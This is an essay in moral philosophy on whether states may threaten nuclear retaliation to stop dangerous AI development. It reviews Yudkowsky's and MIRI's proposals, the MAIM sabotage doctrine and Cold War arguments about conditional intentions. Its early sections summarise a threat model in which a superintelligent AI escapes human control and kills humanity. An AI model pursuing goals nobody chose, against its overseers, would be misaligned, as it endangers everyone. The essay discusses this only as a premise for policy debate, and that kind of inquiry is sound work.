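# The Ethics of Threatening Nuclear Retaliation to Stop AI Development

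## What has been proposed, and what a nuclear threat against AI development would be

Some people believe that a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, and that states should be ready to use force to stop anyone from building it. Nuclear weapons are the greatest force that states have, so this belief revives a question from the Cold War: can it be right to threaten nuclear retaliation if carrying out the threat would be wrong? Philosophers, strategists and bishops worked out most of the arguments when the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other's society in order to prevent a war. A threat to stop an AI project has different stakes and a different sort of target.

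Suppose state A, which has nuclear weapons, learns that a rival, state B, is about to train an AI system far more capable than any before it. A's leaders believe the finished system would probably escape human control and kill everyone, so they warn B that they will retaliate with nuclear weapons if it completes the system. If B's leaders believe the warning and stop, nobody dies, and the threat may have saved humanity. If they continue, A's leaders must either back down or kill millions of people, nearly all of whom had no part in the project. Killing them would not undo the system, which would already exist. Most people would call that retaliation wrong. But the threat could work only if B expected A to carry it out, and the surest way to make B expect that is for A to intend it. If it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, as the Wrongful Intentions Principle holds, then A's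 leaders may not intend to retaliate, however much good is at stake.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect that it will fail or that the consequences will outweigh the gains. A state deters by denial when it fortifies its border so heavily that an invader expects to fail. It deters by punishment when it cannot stop the invasion but can burn the invader's cities afterwards, so that the invader expects to regret winning. A threat to bomb a data centre before it finishes its work is a threat of denial. A's warning to B is a threat of punishment, because B could still complete the system but would expect retaliation for doing so.

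Strategists also classify nuclear strikes by their targets. A counterforce strike hits military forces, such as missile silos, submarine bases and command posts. A countervalue strike hits what a society values, which in practice means its cities and the people in them. The distinction is imprecise in practice, because bases lie near towns and fallout drifts, but it matters morally because soldiers and civilians have different standing in the ethics of war. Under mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker, the most important threat was against cities. An AI project fits neither category well, because a private company may own the data centre, civilians may staff it, and it may stand at the edge of a large town.

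The word "retaliation" can mislead here because, in the case above, B has attacked nobody. A would be retaliating for the completion of a computer system, and its strike would be first use, meaning that A would fire nuclear weapons before B had fired any.

Deterrence also depends on whether the rival believes the threat. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy summarizes the usual view of nuclear theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis that once both sides have nuclear weapons, a contest between them depends less on their relative power than on which side will take more risk. A government convinced that an AI would kill its whole population anyway might take a great deal of risk, but a rival that thought the danger imaginary might not understand why and might take the threat for a bluff.

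### Why anyone would use force against a computer system

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about it for two decades, holds that building it with present methods would most likely end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) outlines the institute's reasoning. A modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can confidently predict from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation, or change them to give it a chosen goal. AI systems are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A system that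 outthought people at everything and had goals nobody had chosen might kill humanity on purpose, for example to stop people from building a competitor, or incidentally while pursuing something else.

They add that if AI systems take over AI research, going from roughly human ability to far beyond it could take months or a few years, leaving little time for diplomacy once the danger is clear.

The argument has many critics. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the best-known book that makes the argument, finds it unproven. Even people who take the danger seriously often put the chance of extinction nearer one in ten than near certainty. But anyone who accepts the argument has two reasons to think about force. First, the system would kill everyone on earth wherever it was built, so a ban that binds only the countries that sign it does not protect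 even them. Second, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

### Yudkowsky's article and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the subject notorious with a proposal in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called for AI companies to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought its demands were too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap over the years.

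If intelligence showed that a country outside the moratorium was building a cluster, he wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state openly that avoiding extinction by AI matters more than avoiding an all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

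VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". That would be a punishment threat, like A's warning to B. Two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky denied that he wanted this. He wrote that he had meant the allies should bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and promised to use them in reply. He was asking the allies to accept the risk of the other side's retaliation. He still thought the taboo on first use made sense, and he saw no reason to destroy a data centre with a nuclear weapon when a conventional one would do.

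The article's wording supports him. The only attack in it is an airstrike on a data centre, and it contains no nuclear threat. The misreading is understandable, because the sentence about nuclear exchange does not specify who would fire first and comes straight after a ranking of AI extinction above nuclear war. Some readers on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, seem to have misread it the same way.

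Part of the objection in VICE still holds after the correction. An American airstrike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese one on a data centre in San Antonio, would start a war between nuclear powers, which could kill billions. But the description of Yudkowsky as willing to kill those billions does not hold. A government that bombs a building, knowing that its enemy may answer with missiles, takes a terrible risk with other people's lives, but it has not announced that it will itself destroy a country. Someone might condemn both policies, but the arguments against them differ.

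Yudkowsky's clarification also makes an argument about deterrence, using a scenario in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia builds a GPU cluster and promises a nuclear response to any attack on it. He thought the worst outcome would be for Russia to expect the allies to back down when they had already concluded that they must strike regardless. He argued that the allies should therefore announce well in advance what they will do. He thought this would hold even if they were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know what they believe. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a country outside its treaty, and he did not expect it to happen.

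A remark Yudkowsky made the day before bears more directly on the ethics of threats. He wrote that laws and treaties rest on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. Threatening these things without ever having to do them, he wrote, is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. He acknowledged that George Orwell, who he said cared more about how many people actually died, had a point on the other side. Yudkowsky was defending a treaty backed by conventional force, which he thought worth the harm it might cause. But the same reasoning counts against a nuclear threat. If threatening is nearly as bad as doing, then threatening to destroy a country is nearly as bad as destroying it, even when the threat works.

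### The book and the draft agreements

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, repeated the position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want states to be prepared to bomb unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, arguing that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can. A reviewer in The Spectator (*The end is nigh*) objected that this policy had a huge chance of starting a thermonuclear war and so causing the extinction it was meant to prevent. The reviewer also doubted that the great powers would trust one another's strikes, or that China would do nothing while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. These objections are to the consequences of the policy the book proposes, which is one of military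 strikes.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It. A note to the draft's first article describes the creation of even one superintelligence by a country outside the treaty as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". It adds that states must treat it accordingly, but does not specify a response.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the best text on the details of enforcement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That limit is low, since by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times as much computation. The coalition would also inspect every cluster larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half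 a million dollars.

Article XII bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act before any attack. Any party may take "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, whether or not it has signed, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council come first, except in emergencies. Parties may then turn to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy hardware and facilities. The attacker must keep the action necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory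 or change a regime. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes cyber and military action as a resort "in extremis".

Article XII names no particular weapon, so it neither authorises nor rules out a nuclear one. The commentary refers to narrowly targeted airstrikes, and the precedents are conventional or digital: the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. A threat to punish a country would not fit the text. The article allows force only to prevent superintelligence, which retaliation for a finished project would not do, and requires force to end when the dangerous work ends.

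Scher and colleagues call the arrangement a deterrence regime, and they say so explicitly because they think clarity makes it work better. A state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and remain open to attack afterwards if it starts to build. The regime's weak point is a nuclear power that never signed the agreement. Parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it, but that promise doesn't bind a state outside the agreement, and an airstrike on its soil would carry exactly the risk that Yudkowsky asked the allies to accept.

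### Deterrence by sabotage

A second line of thought starts from rivalry between great powers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They begin by spying on it, move to covert cyberattacks, and may eventually strike the data centres physically. The three writers presented MAIM partly as a description of the present, because they thought sabotage was so easy that the great powers already lived under such a regime.

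Their motive partly overlaps with MIRI's. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress what a state could do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. The state might invent weapons that neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents and leave them at its mercy. They also cite the danger of losing control of the AI, which would alarm even the builder's allies. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human in the loop. They argue that data centres make good targets because their size and heat make them hard to hide underground.

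In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works through pre-emption, whereas mutual assured destruction works through retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it needs neither, because a project that rivals will wreck is a bad investment regardless of who wrecks it.

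Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raised a harder objection, and David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, made a similar one. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it may as well defy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, which would slow its research, and that small acts of sabotage would warn it of larger ones. If it still pressed on, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify. They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

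The objection matters because punishment is the obvious remedy for it. A threat to a country's cities makes defiance far worse for that country than compliance. Punishment would also become more appealing if data centres became harder to hit, because a country can be threatened even if its data centres can't be found and bombed. Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year, and that small, scattered clusters would be much harder to police.

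Nuclear threats against non-nuclear acts already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have indicated they would be willing to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They cite this to show that a deterrent can work without a precise red line, and they do not suggest threatening nuclear force over AI.

### Four policies

None of these proposals includes nuclear punishment of a country that builds a forbidden AI. Yudkowsky rejects first use, the draft agreement limits force to prevention, and Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on sabotage. None of the proposals came from a government. Some official or strategist elsewhere may have proposed nuclear punishment, but the best-known advocates of force have not. Their reasoning might still lead someone to threaten it, and that policy should be distinguished from three others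 that involve nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky did propose a *conventional strike at nuclear risk*, meaning a non-nuclear attack on AI facilities by a state that knows the other side may respond with nuclear weapons. The draft agreement and MAIM would also permit such a strike whenever the builder is a nuclear power. This raises the question of how much risk of nuclear war a state may impose on the rest of the world to remove a danger it believes is greater.

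Russia's promise in Yudkowsky's example is a *protective nuclear threat*, in which the country building the AI vows to retaliate with nuclear weapons if its facilities are attacked. The moral question is whether a right of self-defence can cover a project that may endanger everyone, including the people the threat deters.

A *nuclear strike on the project* would use nuclear weapons against the AI facilities themselves, to stop the work. The closest published discussion is Michael Vermeer's report on ways to fight an AI that has already escaped control. One option it considers is a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse might burn out the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer judges the effect highly uncertain. He also concludes that the damage to vital infrastructure and the risk of escalation make the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.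 A strike on the project would target machines, so the ethical question is whether stopping them could justify civilian deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend.

The *punishment threat* is directed at a country. Those who make it hope never to carry it out, and if the time comes to do so, the project they wanted to stop will already have succeeded. The moral question is whether they may form the intention to do something indefensible because that intention might make the act unnecessary.

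## When is it wrong to intend a wrongful act?

State A's leaders can warn B of retaliation without intending to carry it out, and they can also intend it secretly. The best-known moral argument against nuclear deterrence is about the intention rather than the warning. If the argument is sound, A's leaders do wrong as soon as they resolve to retaliate, even if B gives in and they never do it.

### What a conditional intention is

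A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a certain condition comes about. Ferrero (2009) argues in *Conditional Intentions* that it is in full force from the moment someone adopts it. If A's leaders intend to retaliate if B completes its system, they must already keep missiles ready, choose targets and avoid any promise that would prevent them from retaliating. The condition narrows what they are committed to doing, but it doesn't weaken or postpone the commitment. If B stops, the intention becomes moot, which means that nobody has carried it out and A's leaders no longer have to do anything to fulfill it.

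A person can intend to do something if a condition is met and still hope that it never is. Ferrero takes an example from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which Masetto means to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, but would much prefer that he never tried. The philosopher Gregory Kavka noted in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that people usually form an intention because they want to do the thing or want its results. The deterrer's case is odder, because deterrers want to have the intention itself and may have no desire to act on it.

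A threat is a message, and it may be a bluff. Predicting that one will retaliate is also different from intending to. A president who thinks "if they finish that machine, I'll probably be angry enough to fire" is predicting a future state of mind and has not yet committed to anything.

Accepting a risk is the hardest of these to distinguish from intending. Kavka compares a driver who speeds an ill person to hospital, knowing that the speed might cause a fatal accident, with a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang and so risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. Neither intends to kill anyone now. A state that builds a nuclear arsenal without deciding whether it would ever fire is rather like the youth.

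### The Wrongful Intentions Principle

The Wrongful Intentions Principle holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Its conditional form, the one relevant to deterrence, holds that if an act would be wrong in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should they arise. Kavka, who went on to reject the principle, thought philosophers rarely stated it because it seemed so obvious. He found at least implicit acceptance of it in Abelard, Aquinas and Kant, and also in the utilitarians Bentham and Sidgwick, who judged conduct by its results.

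He gives several reasons for its appeal. If a man sets out to commit a murder and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, most people would think him just as bad as a murderer. If another man plans a wrong and then changes his mind, most people would say that he has corrected a fault, so there must have been a fault to correct. People also naturally treat an intention as the beginning of the act, and so judge the two together.

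Intending a wrongful act seems to be just as wrong when the intention is conditional. Suppose a man intends to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, but the neighbour happens to stay polite. The man is as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had received the insult and carried out the killing, because he deserves no credit for his neighbour's politeness.

A condition can sometimes make an intention permissible, though. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), points out that one may intend to imprison somebody if a court convicts him, but not intend to imprison him whatever happens. The conviction makes the imprisonment legitimate, whereas an insult does not make a killing legitimate. The test for a conditional intention is therefore whether the act would be permissible once the condition was met, so no condition can justify intending an act that is always wrong.

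Kenny also quotes Barrie Paskins's argument that how intentions compare with acts depends on whether a person is looking back or still deciding. Looking back, someone who planned a beating and carried it out has more to regret than someone whose plan failed. But someone still deciding what to do cannot choose the plan as a milder alternative to the beating. Adopting the plan means deciding to carry it out, so a ban on the act already rules out planning it.

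These are good reasons to think that intentions matter. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* lists what a critic of the principle must explain, including why a failed murder plot is wrong and why nobody calls a reflex movement immoral. But a critic could accept all of this and still doubt that *every* intention to do wrong is wrong. The man with the gun was dangerous and wanted his victim dead. A deterrer may not be dangerous in the same way or want anyone dead, and the familiar cases don't show whether an intention to do wrong is still wrong without those features.

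A Wisconsin doctoral thesis, *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), defends the principle as having no exceptions, arguing that no moral theory could guide action without it. The worry is presumably that a theory requiring people to intend an act and also not to do it would leave them unsure what to do. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), had already denied that this was inconsistent. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so it is possible to approve of one and condemn the other.

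### The argument against deterrence

With the principle in hand, the case against nuclear deterrence is short:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence has to threaten.
2. Deterrence requires an intention to use them in those ways if it fails.
3. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.

It follows that deterrence is wrong even if it works and nobody ever fires a weapon. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan (1985) calls this the Deontologist's Argument, after deontology, the family of moral views that hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. He thought it was probably the most widely accepted moral objection to deterrence, although he did not accept it himself.

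Kenny was its best-known advocate, first in a 1965 essay and then in his book. Paskins held it too. McMahan also cites the Catholic theologian J. Bryan Hehir, who reported that in traditional moral theology a formed intention to do evil is as culpable as the evil itself. None of them had much difficulty accepting that using the weapons would be wrong, since a strike on a city kills enormous numbers of civilians. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

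Kenny concedes that deterrence may not require an intention to retaliate, at least on the president's part. A president need only keep the option open, because an enemy who is unsure what the president would do has enough reason to be afraid. But Kenny thinks this makes little moral difference. If it is absolutely wrong to massacre a population, nobody may keep that option open, and being willing to do it is as wrong as intending to do it.

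Kenny then considers the missile crews, who must be ready to fire if ordered, whatever the president privately thinks. The armed forces select and train them for that readiness. Every serviceman Kenny had spoken to hoped deeply that the order would never come. Kenny respected the military profession, and what he found most horrible about deterrence was that it made willingness to commit mass murder a mark of the good serviceman.

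Some Catholics tried to resist the conclusion. In The Times in 1983, Clifford Longley set out an argument that he attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes. If I have a duty to prevent the occasion for an immoral act, and only by intending the act can I be sure that the occasion will never arise, then the intention cannot be immoral. Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never happen, and that deterrence offers no such certainty anyway. Kenny calls this reply decisive, but it works only against a deterrer who is certain. Someone who believes that the intention will *very probably* prevent the disaster can still have it, and Kavka based his counterexample to the principle on a case of this kind.

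### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence and thought that actual deterrence involves the intention to retaliate. But he disputed the premise that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, and asked whether that prohibition is absolute.

If the rule against intending a wrongful act is not absolute, a good enough result can outweigh the wrong of having the intention. A defender of deterrence will say that peace is such a result. The rule alone then can't settle whether deterrence is wrong, because the answer also depends on how well deterrence works and what would happen without it.

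Suppose instead that the prohibition is absolute. McMahan holds that the stronger a duty is, the more wrong it is to breach it and the more it takes to release someone from it. Murder, for example, is worse than lying and takes more to excuse. Nothing releases anyone from an absolute duty, so all absolute duties must be equally strong and all breaches of them equally wrong. This implies that running a successful deterrent, which kills nobody, is as wrong as destroying a country, a conclusion McMahan thinks absurd.

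McMahan adds that the argument's supporters don't seem to believe it. If they did, they would demand that their governments disarm at once. Paskins, one of those supporters, asked only for deep cuts. He compared the West to a man whose mistress is suicidally dependent on him. The affair is wrong, but ending it abruptly would also be wrong. McMahan replies that nobody would propose that a government burning cities should stop gradually.

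Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, answers the charge about equal wrongness. Calling two acts impermissible means only that neither has an adequate justification, and one may still be far worse than the other. Someone forced to fire a pistol at a baby with either five or six chambers loaded should choose five, but both acts are forbidden. This seems right, and McMahan himself allows that an absolutist may think it worse to kill a hundred people than to kill one. The inconsistency McMahan finds in Paskins is also weaker evidence than it looks, since people are often reluctant to accept the conclusions of sound arguments. But the dilemma remains in a less dramatic form. If the ban on the intention is absolute, a state must give up its deterrent whatever the consequences, and if the ban is not absolute, someone has to weigh those consequences.

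### Is the intention wrong in itself?

One explanation of the principle is that people are more likely to do what they intend to do, so it is wrong to intend to do something terrible. Kenny thought that intentions were especially likely to lead to acts in nuclear war. Cabinets in the Second World War had months to reconsider their plans, but a president with half an hour before the missiles land will mostly do what peacetime plans and attitudes have prepared him to do.

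But if that is the whole explanation, the principle fails whenever an intention makes the act less likely. McMahan imagines two small countries facing the same nuclear enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read the Deontologist's Argument and deliberately left open whether they would retaliate, though they know they might fire under pressure. The enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria.

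The chance that a country fires is the chance that it is attacked multiplied by the chance that it would retaliate if attacked. In an example with invented numbers, Sinceria faces a 1 per cent chance of attack and is certain to retaliate, while Incertia faces a 10 per cent chance and would retaliate half the time. Sinceria then has a 1 per cent chance of committing a massacre and Incertia a 5 per cent chance, but the Deontologist's Argument implies that only Sinceria acts wrongly.

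Kenny has a partial answer to this. Under his version of the argument, Incertia's leaders are also wrong, because they have kept massacre open as an option. But he must still condemn Sinceria's leaders for a resolve that makes a massacre less likely. He can't justify this by the danger of them acting on the resolve, so he has to hold that the intention is wrong in itself.

A case of Dworkin's suggests that this may be partly true. In it, a shield sends half of all incoming missiles back to their launch sites. Many of the enemy's launchers are near cities, so the shield endangers civilians there. A second device, borrowed from Kavka, deflects half of the missiles onto cities chosen by its owner. The two devices might put the same number of civilians at the same risk.

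Dworkin asks what each owner would do if the civilians became safer. If the enemy moved its launchers into the desert, the owner of the shield would have no reason to object. If the enemy evacuated its cities, the owner of the second device would have to re-aim it at wherever the people had gone, because the plan works only while they are in danger. Most people will think the second device is worse, and the amount of risk can't explain the difference.

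The cases count against both simple answers. Intending to kill civilians seems wrong in itself, apart from the danger it creates, but it is hard to believe that this makes the intention impermissible even when it makes their deaths less likely.

McMahan would replace the argument with one about risk. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong for citizens to support a policy that risks mass murder in their name. This argument counts against both Sinceria and Incertia, and more strongly against Incertia, but not against a leader who secretly bluffs and would certainly never fire. McMahan admits that it is not absolute, so a large enough danger on the other side could override it.

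### Dworkin's reversal

Dworkin agrees with Kenny that it is wrong to use nuclear weapons against civilians and wrong to threaten to, but he rejects Kenny's inference that the intention is wrong because the act is. Dworkin thinks one should first ask whether we are entitled to threaten these people, and that the answer settles whether we may carry out the threat.

His model is a scheme that makes drunk drivers pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents. Without warning, it would be unfair to take money from a drunk driver who had hurt nobody and give it to strangers. Once the state has announced the scheme, the driver has no complaint, because he knew about the penalty, could have avoided it, and had no right to drive drunk.

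A defender of the Wrongful Intentions Principle can accept all of this. In Dworkin's example, both the intention and the act are permissible, so nobody permissibly intends a wrongful act. The example is therefore not an exception to the principle, though it does support a different view of which one's permissibility explains the other's.

The reversal changes the questions we ask about deterrence. An aggressor's leaders are like the drunk driver because they choose whether to attack and have no right to do so. The aggressor's civilians are different because they cannot prevent the attack and most have no part in it. Dworkin concludes that we may not threaten these civilians, and that this is why we may not bomb them.

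He considers whether the threat could be justified to Soviet civilians as being in their own interest, because it made a conventional war less likely. He doubts that anyone has evidence for this. He also objects that it is paternalistic to endanger people for their own good when they have no control over those who endanger them. Finally, he sees a special wrong in being the intended target of harm. People accept the deaths that traffic causes, but they would not accept an institution that brought the same benefits by killing the same number of people on purpose.

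### The argument applied to AI development

A punishment threat against B fits the Deontologist's Argument closely. The argument's premise that carrying out the threat would be wrong is, if anything, easier to defend here than in the Cold War. If B's system is as dangerous as A believes, retaliation would save nobody and would kill millions of people whom the system was about to kill anyway. If the system is harmless, A would have killed them by mistake. Unless A is bluffing, its leaders intend to carry out the threat if B proceeds, and so, on Kenny's view, do the crews who stand ready to obey them. The threat is therefore wrong under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, even if B abandons the project.

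McMahan's dilemma also becomes sharper. Kenny could say that people would survive the alternative to deterrence. Even in the worst days of martial law, he wrote, nobody in Warsaw wanted the West to end their troubles with a nuclear bomb. But if the alternative is extinction, an absolute ban on the intention requires A to let everyone die rather than resolve to do something it would probably never have to do. A ban that is not absolute looks easy to override, provided the danger is real and the threat would work.

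Whether A may risk retaliating is a separate question, and in one respect the AI case looks worse than deterring a nuclear attack. On Ferrero's account, people must act on a conditional intention once they believe the condition holds, even if it doesn't. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else after the missiles have landed, but the completion of an AI system might leave no visible trace, so A could destroy B's cities because of a bad intelligence report.

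Dworkin's questions give a more mixed result. B's leaders can avoid the retaliation by stopping their project, which they have no right to continue if it endangers everyone. B's civilians are in the same position as the Soviet civilians were, except that they too would die if the system killed everyone, so A's threat could be in their interest. For anyone who already accepts A's view of the danger, that answers Dworkin's doubt about the evidence, but not his other objections. B's civilians have no say in what A does, and A's plan still depends on keeping them in danger. If they all moved into deep shelters, A would need bigger weapons, even though the AI project had not changed.

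Yudkowsky had a different reason for saying that threatening force is morally close to using it. He wanted supporters of his treaty to be honest about what enforcing it could involve. He placed himself closer to the novelist Robert Heinlein than to Orwell. Heinlein thought that citizens were no better than the police officers who carried guns on their behalf. Yudkowsky thought Orwell would see a large moral difference between threatening force and using it in a tax system where nearly everyone pays and very few people go to jail.

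Yudkowsky's claim is broader than the Wrongful Intentions Principle because it applies to bluffs as well as sincere threats. It is also milder because it contains no absolute prohibition. He thinks some threats of force are worth making because he would be prepared to defend the force itself. By that standard, A's leaders could not justify their threat just by pointing out that nobody had died, but would also have to be prepared to defend the destruction of B.

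## Kavka's three paradoxes of deterrence

Any exception to the Wrongful Intentions Principle would most likely be a threat that prevents a great evil and that nobody ever has to carry out. Kavka's 1978 paper centers on such a threat. He argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. From this he drew the stranger conclusions that a good and rational person cannot form that intention, and that such a person may therefore be right to try to become worse. He called all three conclusions paradoxes because each looks absurd but has a good argument behind it. Each also contradicts a "bridge principle", his name for a rule, such as the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that connects our judgments of actions with our judgments of the people who perform them.

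### Nation N

Kavka's example is a Cold War superpower he calls nation N. Its leaders believe that only a threat of nuclear retaliation can reliably stop their rival from attacking, or from using blackmail to dominate the world. They are confident the threat will work if they mean it, but they fear that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. They also know it would be wrong to retaliate after a surprise attack had obliterated N. Retaliation would punish the rival's leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to the atmosphere to destroy the human race.

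N's leaders are in a Special Deterrent Situation. People are in one when they reasonably and correctly believe that four conditions hold:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, they probably have to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do about as much as the offence, or less.
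4. If the offence occurred anyway, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the response.

The need for a sincere intention is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy. A threat deters because the other side believes it, so a convincing bluff would work just as well. The condition holds only if the other side would probably see through a bluff, perhaps because the defender lies badly or makes decisions by committee. Kavka therefore expected few real cases. But he noted that writers on nuclear strategy often said deterrence required a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the Cold War might have been such a case.

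Whether the intention is worth having depends on how much it reduces the chance of an attack, as well as on the two harms. Suppose an attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people. If the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, expected deaths fall from 50 million to 4 million. If it cuts the chance only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, expected deaths stay at 2 million, because an attack would be half as likely but would lead to twice as many deaths. Kavka reprinted the paper in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) and rewrote this condition to require that, given the probabilities as well as the harms, a rational utilitarian assessment would substantially favour having the intention.

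### What to do when a great deal is at stake

The argument also needs a moral assumption. Kavka assumes that people should perform the most useful act whenever a very great deal of utility is at stake. The most useful act is the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the best results on average once each possible result is weighted by its probability. "A very great deal" means something like the difference between life and death for a very large number of people. He then restricts the assumption to cases in which:

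- the stakes are harms to prevent rather than benefits to gain;
- people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent does not perform the most useful act;
- the most useful act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, meaning something that absolutists consider wrong whatever the consequences.

Limiting the assumption to disasters and injustices makes it easier to accept. It is doubtful that anyone may do a serious injustice to one person just to make others better off, but more plausible that someone may do it to prevent a disaster full of grave injustices. Kavka thought that here he agreed with philosophers such as Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who treated some acts as forbidden but acknowledged that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions.

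The limit on risk is there to satisfy absolutists, who hold that nobody may ever deliberately kill the innocent. With the limit in place, the assumption never recommends such killing, only forming an intention that will very probably keep the occasion for it from arising. Absolutists can accept this unless they also think it absolutely wrong to intend a wrong, to make oneself less virtuous on purpose, or to knowingly risk doing evil. Kavka admitted in a footnote that these stricter views would block some or all of his paradoxes, and in the 1987 version he claimed to accommodate only "some absolutists". That excludes Kenny, who thinks even being willing to massacre a population is absolutely wrong. Kavka's argument therefore gives Kenny no reason to change his mind unless he first agrees that absolute bans cover only acts, not states of mind.

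The 1987 version also extends the assumption to cases where nobody can calculate reliable probabilities. In these cases, a great deal is at stake if some possible outcomes are vastly better than others. This extension fits nuclear war better, but it makes the assumption easier to dispute, because people need another way to tell which act is most useful.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

The first paradox follows from the definition and the assumption. By definition, it would be wrong for N to retaliate. But the intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent an unjust catastrophe and very likely to succeed, so the risk that N will retaliate is small. The case meets all three restrictions, so it is right for N's leaders to form the intention. It can therefore be right to form the intention to do something one knows would be wrong, which contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

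Kavka explains that the principle makes the morality of an intention depend only on the act intended. This usually makes sense, because most intentions affect the world only by leading to acts. But an intention can also have what he calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on anyone acting on it. N's intention changes what its rival does. If it works, N has no occasion to retaliate, so the intended act never takes place. In N's situation, this effect on the rival matters far more than the small risk that N will retaliate, but the principle doesn't take it into account.

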